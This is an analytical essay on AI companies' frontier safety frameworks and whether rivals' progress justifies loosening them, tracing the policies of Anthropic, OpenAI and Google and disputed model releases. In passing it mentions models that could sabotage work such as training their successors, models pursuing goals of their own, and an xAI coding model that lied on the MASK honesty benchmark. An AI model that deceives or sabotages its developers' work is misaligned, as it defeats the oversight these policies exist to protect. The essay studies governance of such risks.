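# When Competitive Pressure Justifies an AI Company in Departing from Its Safety Commitments

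## What AI companies promised, and the argument for departing from it

The most capable AI models come from a few companies, including Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Since 2023 many of them have published safety commitments, which are public statements of what they will or will not do to limit severe risks from their models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Some companies have since weakened their commitments, or reserved the right to, arguing that rivals would go ahead anyway. Whether this argument justifies the change depends partly on facts about the AI industry and partly on old questions in moral philosophy about promises and about harm that would have happened regardless.

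### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A developer states what level of ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. It also explains how it will test for dangerous abilities, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can tell that it is keeping its word. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or pause. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve that had done so.

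Anthropic (2023), for example, promised two safeguards in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy for any model that would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with what search engines and textbooks already offer, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Before training such a model, Anthropic would make its security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and that states could do so only at significant expense. It would release the model only if world-class experts had tried for dozens of hours on each topic to get seriously dangerous help from it and failed. If either safeguard was missing, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until it was ready.

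To catch models before they crossed the threshold, Anthropic promised to test them every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). It designed the tests to trigger early, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The financial promise suggests that Anthropic foresaw the cost of stopping when it made the commitment.

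Models have since reached such thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, so it switched on the stronger safeguards and did not have to pause. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of two levels in its framework. The 2025 version of that framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

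### Rewriting, escape clauses and breach

A company departs from a commitment when it stops meeting it. It can do so in three ways, and they raise different questions.

A company can rewrite a commitment before it has to act on it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023), Anthropic said it was adopting its policy unilaterally, and many readers understood its pledge to pause as holding whatever rivals did. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February with a version that separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It explained that it preferred to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels, where one company might be unable to put the required safeguards in place alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work at Anthropic, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise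 the policy. Some readers replied to his post that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at will.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra had neared the Critical threshold. A rewrite at that stage may tighten the rules or loosen them. Only loosening them is a departure, but doing so that late leaves the people who relied on the old rules little time to respond.

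An escape clause in a policy lets the company relax a requirement in stated circumstances. METR recommended one from the start, for the case in which cautious developers slow down and incautious ones do not. A company that uses such a clause technically complies with its policy, so the dispute becomes whether the stated circumstances have actually occurred. Karnofsky thought it more honest to rewrite the policy. He expected that if Anthropic invoked an escape clause in conditions like those of early 2026, nobody would be alarmed, and other developers would learn that commitments lapse as soon as they become inconvenient.

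The plainest kind of departure is a breach, in which the commitment stands and the company fails to meet it. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists several small breaches from the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal, and its explanations do not mention competitors. In a breach under competitive pressure, by contrast, a company would release a model past the threshold without the required safeguards, leaving its policy unchanged, because a rival was about to release one too.

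### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the chance of severe harm from a company's models, taken by themselves. Marginal risk is the risk those models add to what the world would face from other developers anyway.

Suppose a company's model would, on its own, have a 2 percent chance of leading to a catastrophic attack within a year. This is its absolute risk, while its marginal risk is the amount its release adds to the world's total risk. Suppose a rival has already released a model with the same absolute risk. If the same few people would carry out the attack with either model, and they need only one, the company's release leaves the total at about 2 percent and its marginal risk is close to zero. If the two models would reach entirely separate attackers, the chance of at least one attack rises to 3.96 percent (1 − 0.98 × 0.98), and the marginal risk is nearly as large as the absolute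 risk. The marginal risk is negative if the company's model helps defenders enough to lower the total, for example by half a percentage point to 1.5 percent.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company cannot work out its marginal risk from tests on its own model. That risk depends on who would use which model and for what. And if ten companies all serve the same would-be attackers, each can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero while the total risk remains 2 percent.

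Companies' thresholds already involve a comparison. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, for example, counts the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021. Marginal risk analysis also includes rivals' present and future models in the baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines it as arguing that the company's own risks are relatively lower given those that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. Whether those other risks are in fact unavoidable is usually the point in dispute.

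### The replacement argument

The replacement argument is the argument that a company may do something risky because, if it does not, others will. Written out as a case for departing from a safety commitment, it has four premises:

1. If the company does not take the risky step, such as training or releasing a model without the promised safeguards, its rivals will.
2. So holding back would not lower the expected harm, and might raise it.
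3. An act that adds no harm, or that averts a worse harm, is permissible.
4. This permission outweighs or cancels the company's commitment to hold back.

If all four are true, the company may depart from its commitment.

Companies seldom spell out the last two premises. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic covers the first two fairly fully. It argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. The policy's closest statement to premise 3 is that, from society's point of view, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". That is a moral claim, and in 2023 Anthropic took something close to the opposite view. In a footnote to its first policy, it excluded other companies' language models from the risk baseline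 to avoid a race to the bottom, and denied that catastrophic risk from those models would make the same risk from its own acceptable.

Premise 1 also gives premise 2 less support than it appears to. Even if rivals take the same step, the company may add to the harm by taking it too, for example if the two models reach different attackers. Premise 1 also leaves out when rivals will take the step. If the nearest rival is a year behind, a company that holds back for six months delays the danger by six months, and safeguards may improve in that time. Anthropic allows for this in its 2026 policy, which commits it to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This is a competitor-contingent commitment, meaning one that applies only if rivals behave in a stated way or the company has a clear lead.

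The next two sections, on the policies and on release decisions, supply most of the evidence on premise 1. Premise 2 depends on the risk calculation in the section after those, and on how one company's departure changes what its rivals do, because the company can't treat their behavior as fixed if they react to its own. Premise 3 combines two moral principles. The sections on acts that someone else would have done and on complicity test the principle that an act is permissible if it adds no harm, and the section on dirty hands tests the principle that an act is permissible if it averts a worse harm. Premise 4 depends on what a broken promise adds. The section on outside checks returns to the factual premises, for which the company often holds the best evidence.

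### Four versions that companies and their defenders run together

People who say "if we don't, someone else will" may be making any of four claims. They often make more than one in the same sentence, and evidence for one then seems to support the others.

The futility version of the argument is that stopping makes no difference. A company making it needs evidence that a rival has a comparable model, or will have one at about the same time, and that the rival's model would do the harm by itself. A release that has already happened is much better evidence than a forecast. OpenAI's 2025 framework has an escape clause for this case, which applies only once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Karnofsky gave weaker evidence when he wrote that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity.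 He chose not to name them, so readers have to rely on his judgement. The futility argument is of little use to the leading company, which has no rival's release to point to. Moreover, if the same harm would happen either way, holding back makes the world no worse off, and the company's promise is still a reason to do it.

The stronger claim is that if the careful company stops, a less careful one will lead and the outcome will be worse. To support this, the company must show that its safeguards are better than its rival's and that the leading company's safeguards make a real difference to the harm. It must show this for the safeguards it will have after the departure too, because the argument fails if the company drops the precautions that made it more careful. OpenAI's clause guards against this by requiring OpenAI to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and to share information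 that supports the claim.

Another argument is that a company that falls behind loses its influence on safety research and policy, and Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons. To support it, a company would have to show that its influence comes from having the most capable models, that it has used that influence to reduce risk, and that what it expects to achieve is worth the danger it adds in the meantime. Anthropic's record is mixed. By its account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and the principles behind such policies helped inform early AI laws, but safety gained little traction with the US federal government. Anthropic's place among the leading developers may have contributed to the successes, but they followed from its making a commitment, so they are poor evidence that it needs to loosen one to keep its influence.

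Fairness is a different kind of reason. A company can object that it should not have to be cautious alone while its competitors take its customers and staff. The losses can be real. OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and that this had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. A company that relies on fairness does not need premise 2, since it can admit that holding back would lower the risk and still object to doing so alone. It does need to show how large its losses are, that its rivals are refusing to do their share, and that it has offered to hold back if they do.

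That last point has become easier to test. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry should put competition aside on safety and hinted at a coordinated plan. In November the company proposed shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. If rivals are willing to agree to terms, a company that goes ahead without an agreement can hardly complain that keeping its commitments would have meant stopping alone. Even if rivals refuse, the appeal to fairness between competitors leaves out the people who would suffer in a catastrophe, who are not competing with anyone. A company that departs from its commitments moves part of its burden onto them.

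## How safety policies came to make allowance for rivals

In 2023, METR recommended an escape clause for companies facing incautious rivals, on the condition that any company using it say openly that its scaling (building ever more capable models) was no longer safe. Few companies would want to tell their customers and regulators that, so they had a reason to use the clause sparingly. METR left the exact wording to each company, and the clauses they wrote differ in what triggers them, how sure the company must be about its rivals, what it must disclose, and how much protection remains after it uses the clause.

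### Anthropic's exceptions of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic rated its models at the time ASL-2 and wrote out the safeguards for ASL-3. It left the higher levels for later, but promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model. The promise to pause covered every level, including those not yet defined. Anthropic also warned that complying might require research breakthroughs, since developers could not generally prove a model safe.

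The exception to this promise was narrow. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe if not stopped. AI also had to be useful for stopping it. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would present its case publicly as far as possible. It set no minimum for the safeguards that would remain, but an ordinary commercial competitor could hardly have triggered the exception.

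The emergency clause permits a risk to prevent a worse harm, but not merely because a rival is taking the same risk. The rest of the 2023 policy follows the same principle. Anthropic defined the catastrophes it was guarding against as ones that an AI model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". On its own, that wording would have allowed the replacement argument, because a company could reply that a rival's model would have caused the same catastrophe. The footnote prevented this by excluding other companies' language models from the risk baseline.

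In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception in version 2 of its policy. The exception now applied if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic could then lower its own required safeguards, on the ground that this would add only a little to the risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

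This version is much easier to trigger. Any frontier developer can set it off, whereas the 2023 example was a rogue state, and the danger only has to be serious. The clause also covers a rival that is forecast to cross the threshold but has not yet done so, and Anthropic did not specify how confident it had to be in the forecast. The moral basis changed from preventing a worse harm to adding only a small harm to a large one, which Anthropic had refused to accept as an excuse in 2023.

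Outside this clause, version 2 was still strict. Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. If the stronger safeguards were not ready, it would use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If those also fell short, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would also pause training any model as capable as one it could not yet secure. Anthropic expected to need such steps rarely, and it believed companies could meet the ASL-3 safeguards if they invested enough and planned ahead.

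Anthropic loosened the policy twice more in 2025 for reasons unrelated to rivals. According to its change log, in March it dropped the promise to define the tests for each level before reaching it, because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. In May, the month it first switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to stop, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not affect the risk much. The March change mattered in 2026, when Anthropic argued that it might be unable to meet the higher levels alone but had still not defined most of them.

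### OpenAI's conditions and Google's reservation

OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025. It covers models at both levels of dangerous capability in OpenAI's framework, High and Critical. If a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area of risk. A rival's careless release of a model that is good at hacking would not excuse weaker protection against biological weapons. OpenAI set four conditions:

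- it must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has changed the risk;
- it must judge that its adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it must acknowledge publicly that it is making the adjustment;
- it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause. OpenAI has to cite something that has already happened, while Anthropic could act on a prediction. OpenAI also has to remain more careful than the rival it is responding to.

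The last condition may offer little protection, however, because it only requires OpenAI's safeguards to be stronger than the rival's. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still meet the condition. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI makes that judgment itself, and the risk added by another dangerous system will often look small when one is already on the market. The public acknowledgment is therefore important, because it gives outsiders their chance to object. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may be changed or removed.

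Google DeepMind gave itself more latitude in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that they would protect society only if all the relevant organizations took similar measures. It added that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. It set no triggering event, standard of proof, duty to announce anything, or minimum safeguards that it would keep regardless. A company could rely on such a reservation at any time, and outsiders would struggle to show that it had done so wrongly. Anthropic adopted similar reasoning a year later.

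In the same month Google dropped a list of applications that its AI principles had ruled out, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Google had written the principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In place of the list, Google promised to stay consistent with international law and human rights, and to weigh whether the benefits of its work substantially outweighed the risks.

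The weapons pledge is a clear example of a commitment that a company dropped outright, citing competition as a reason. It was never part of a frontier safety framework, though, and the rivals that Hassabis and Manyika had in mind were countries at least as much as companies. Hassabis and Manyika make a case for democracies staying ahead in AI, but they do much less to show that Google's pledge was holding democracies back, or that any particular rival was about to build the weapons Google had refused to build.

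### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Until early 2026, Anthropic kept the central rule of its safety policy through every revision. In version 2.2, it still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced that rule. Anthropic explained that it had previously promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It no longer promises this, and it has dropped the general commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fall short.

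The new policy lists four capability thresholds. For each, Anthropic sets out its own plans alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The difference is modest in two cases. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep its protections at least as strong as they are now, and it expects to continue meeting its industry recommendation. It also expects to continue meeting its recommendation for models in a position to sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors.

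The difference is much larger for the more advanced thresholds. If a model could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the developer make theft or misuse unlikely even by capable, well-staffed attackers. It thinks this would probably require the fourth of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to advise governments on detecting such threats. ASL-3 security, as Anthropic defined it in 2024, was not meant to stop a state that deliberately targeted the company. Anthropic has therefore not promised to stop many of the attackers covered by its recommendation.

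At the highest threshold, AI systems can do the work of large research teams or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic recommends that developers at this level protect against top-tier states and their own staff, including the chief executive, and make a strong argument that their models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, tests of its models' behavior, and a central record of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but does not guarantee how safe the result will be. Even the recommended level of security depends on rivals, because developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as possible thieves.

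The old policy required Anthropic to stop if it could not meet the required standard, whereas under the new one it must generally describe the shortfall and explain why the benefits of proceeding justify the risks. The new policy also leaves Anthropic free to proceed when it is unsure what its rivals are doing. The 2024 exception kept the strict safeguards in place unless Anthropic concluded that a rival was ignoring them. Now, under the competitor-contingent commitments in an appendix, the duty to delay a highly capable model depends on clear or strong evidence about competitors.

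### The reasons for the rewrite

In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each party's restraint achieves little unless the others join in. In its announcement, Anthropic described three difficulties behind the change: capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the highest safeguards would be very hard for a single company to put in place.

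Ambiguous evidence of risk is a real problem, but it has little bearing on whether Anthropic should keep its own rule. Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the quick biology tests, but this did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models appeared before such studies could finish. In these cases it applied the stronger safeguards anyway, at what it called reasonable cost. It could not, however, use such uncertain evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, and the political climate made their help still less likely. The uncertain evidence and the political climate are reasons to expect less cooperation, but they do not show that Anthropic needed cooperation to keep its promise.

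Anthropic's best evidence that it needed help comes from RAND. RAND's fifth and highest security level is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking organizations. RAND described that level as "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. But a company that cannot build the safeguard can still keep a promise to pause. The pause might last for years while rivals carried on, so the case for dropping the commitment still depends on what rivals would do.

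Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but thought it "likely enough that we want to prepare for it". There is a good argument for acting early, because a company that waits until a dangerous model is finished and customers are asking for it will rewrite its rules under far worse pressure. Anthropic already had an exception for a rival that ignored the safeguards. But that exception did not help if Anthropic reached a threshold first and faced a long pause while a rival caught up, because the rival might not yet be close to the threshold. Anthropic could have written a narrower exception for that case and otherwise kept the pause. Its announcement instead discusses defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance would be easy, and rejects this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

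Holden Karnofsky gave further reasons in his post on the rewrite. He thought the old policy had design flaws and distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk, and that there was no realistic path to the highest security levels. The point about distortion would hold even if Anthropic had no competitors. If the company must stop when a model crosses a threshold, the people who judge whether it has done so have a motive to conclude that it has not.

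Such a motive could have affected Anthropic's assessments of its models. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report, as promised, on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, so that it would not be relying on those assessments alone. The finding had become a matter of judgment, which pressure can influence more easily than a test score, but none of this shows that fear of a pause did influence it.

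If Karnofsky is right, removing the pause should make it easier for staff to report honestly that a model is dangerous, but it also means that the report has fewer consequences. A motive to distort findings remains, because a company that justifies going ahead by comparing itself with its rivals has reason to exaggerate how close and how careless they are.

The loss of the promise to pause matters beyond Anthropic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, describes the promise as part of the original policy and traces the same elements through versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. GovAI also notes that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. If lawmakers look to company policies to judge what is reasonable, they will now find a less demanding example.

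However, Anthropic must now disclose much more. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report covering the overall level of risk and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must acknowledge significant absolute risk in these reports even when it believes that it adds little to the risk its rivals already create. This keeps something close to METR's original condition that a company going ahead should admit the danger. If Anthropic relies on its rivals' conduct to justify going ahead when risk across the industry is high, it must follow a special procedure, which includes comparing its models and safeguards with theirs.

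The remaining standard is much looser, though. "Acceptable levels" was vague, but it set a limit, and the new test has none. A large risk can pass if the company expects large enough benefits. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally make the final decision. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and "not hard commitments". Its description of catastrophe has become more extreme, going from thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage in 2023 to threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems in 2026.

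The rewrite gave the public more information but weakened the rule. That would be a fair exchange if outsiders could use the information to stop a bad decision, but under the policy they can only criticize one.

### What has changed since

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The passage on rivals in version 3.4 is the same as in version 3.0 except for one added preposition, and it still includes the statement that the feared situation has not arisen. Most of the revisions concern what counts as crossing a threshold and who can check the company's reasoning.

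After readers questioned the wording, Anthropic clarified in the April revision, version 3.1, that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. This had also been true in February. The clarification matters to anyone who took the rewrite as a decision never to pause, but it does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

In May, Anthropic redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The February text covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new text covers models that could replace the scarce, world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. A model must now be more capable to cross the threshold, but damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough. Whether the change loosens the policy overall depends on whether models meet the old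 definition or the new one first.

The threshold for automated research has been harder to define. Anthropic considers it crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is likely to be the cause of a doubling in the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, better methods and more computing power together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

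In July Anthropic specified that the faster pace must exceed both the past pace and the pace it would expect without AI's help. Suppose that progress without AI would have slowed from a ninefold gain to a threefold gain over the same period, and that AI tools brought it back up to ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate expected without it, because a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in succession, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to identify the point at which AI progress starts to accelerate itself, and here progress might only be holding steady. The choice is defensible, but it also affects the company's obligations regarding rivals, because Anthropic defines "highly capable" models by this threshold and its main commitments that depend on what competitors do apply only to those models.

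Anthropic concluded in November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive drafts of the company's investor prospectus. On November 2 Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it reported that it had. It based this conclusion more on the progress it expected from future models and its overall pace than on what it had seen in current models. The day before that report, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding, with some uncertainty, that the model had not crossed the threshold.

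In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, outside reviewers had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development required at least ASL-3 security. Anthropic expected to also require protection against states and a strong case about the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. If it could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, it was to restrict training and release. Under version 3.4, reaching the threshold calls for the company's own plans, while the stricter measures remain recommendations. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. It is also unclear whether the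 commitments that depend on what competitors do now apply. They cover highly capable models that Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop, and Zinner points out that the company has not said which future models it has in mind or when it expects them.

Anthropic has not yet revised the policy to reflect these events. When it last updated its policy page, on December 2, 2026, version 3.4 was still current.

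Anthropic has nevertheless held models back when no rule plainly required it to. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace. The pause fits the freedom to pause that Anthropic spelled out in April, and it shows that a company can still exercise restraint after losing a binding commitment. But Anthropic can end a voluntary pause at any time without showing that any condition has been met.

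In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In Anthropic's policy, the danger comes from whichever developers have the weakest protections. The essay adds a concern about who leads, which would remain even if the foreign developer's safeguards were excellent. This argument differs from the one Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy, and it needs different evidence. But Amodei also thinks the field should slow down, and he wants legislation to limit its speed. He reports that Anthropic has committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. A company can evidently still make unilateral commitments when it does not expect them to make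 it lose the race.

The table below compares the clauses. The last row covers versions 3.0 to 3.4, in which Anthropic's allowance for rivals is part of the policy's basic design.

| Clause | Trigger | Evidence about rivals | Disclosure | Standard that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Incautious developers press on while cautious ones slow down | Left to each company's policy | Company says openly that its scaling is no longer safe | Left to each company's policy |
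| Anthropic, version 1, 2023 | Extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | No set test, but consultation with governments | Public case, as far as possible | None stated |
| Anthropic, version 2, 2024 | Rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | No set test; a forecast is enough | Acknowledges overall risk, including its own, and presses for US regulation | Lowered safeguards, with no stated minimum |
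| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | Public acknowledgment, and information supporting its comparison with the rival | More protective than the rival, with no meaningful rise in overall risk |
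| Anthropic, version 3, 2026 | None needed to fall short of the industry recommendations | Comparison with competitors if their conduct helps justify going ahead at high risk | Risk Reports that admit significant absolute risk | The company's own plans, and benefits that justify the risks |

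## Release decisions made under competition

Companies' release decisions are evidence of how they act under the competitive pressure that the clauses on rivals set rules for. Critics have accused OpenAI of departing from its commitments with GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model they judged dangerous. The relevant facts about each decision are what the company had promised, what it did, what was lost as a result, and whether the company itself cited competitors or outsiders inferred that competition was the reason.

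### OpenAI's disputed releases

On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report on tests and risks that normally accompanies its major models. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had told the Paris AI Action Summit that it still stood by the voluntary commitments it had made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The Seoul commitments concerned frontier models, the most capable ones, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 would not get a separate report because it was not a frontier model. The day after the release, OpenAI issued its new Preparedness Framework. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI planned to keep publishing reports on capabilities, and to add reports on safeguards, with each new model launch.

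The missing report mattered more because OpenAI was also spending less time testing its models. The Financial Times had reported that month that testers now had days, rather than the months they once had, and it linked the change to pressure on OpenAI to stay competitive. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He may be right, since automated tests can be faster without being worse, but outsiders could not judge whether the tests were good enough for GPT-4.1 without the kind of report OpenAI had decided not to publish.

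The new framework also replaced a simpler rule. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the new rules, OpenAI could release a model with High capability once it had put adequate safeguards in place, so the protection the framework offered depended largely on which safeguards it required. Safety experts were split over the changes, and several commended OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily.

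GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend). Gallagher sets out the group's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

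OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test for. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, concluded that the wording was clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted in April 2025, supports them. It had already identified cybersecurity as the only category that triggered the extra safeguards, and its author had no stake in the later dispute. Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had no firm ground for leaving the safeguards out, because it could not show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy without a robust way to test for it.

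California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the dispute matters legally. But no independent body could settle it before the model's release.

OpenAI defended itself by disputing the wording, without mentioning rivals or invoking its clause on them. It therefore did not have to prove anything about its competitors.

Gallagher describes similar defenses at two other companies. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any material increase in performance, but a spokesperson said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied to the update, and later said that Google had run further tests. xAI had pledged not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time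 on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Each of these companies argued that its rule did not cover the case. Gallagher does not report any of them saying that a rival had left it no choice. Executives seem more willing to cite competition when they explain a policy change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

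The claim that competition drove these releases therefore comes mainly from outsiders. Gallagher infers it from how often companies set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. This is a plausible account of the companies' motives, but it does not support the replacement argument, because a company can fear losing customers even if no rival is about to release an equally dangerous model.

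### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its ability to hack. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Two months earlier Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, and none of the four capability thresholds in its new policy concerned hacking, so those thresholds did not require it to restrict Mythos.

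The danger was more than marketing. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

Project Glasswing makes the most sense if Anthropic expected others to build similar models, because defenders benefit from a head start only if attackers will eventually have comparable tools. On this reasoning, rivals' progress is not a reason to stop waiting, as it is in the replacement argument, but a limit on how long defenders have to prepare, which gives a company reason to use that time well.

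OpenAI took a different public position in a cybersecurity plan published that April, arguing against both unrestricted release and confining such abilities to "a small number of selected organizations". It had a commercial interest in this position because a competitor had the leading model. In September it nevertheless adopted a similar restriction, limiting the strongest hacking abilities of its own Astra model to a small group of testers.

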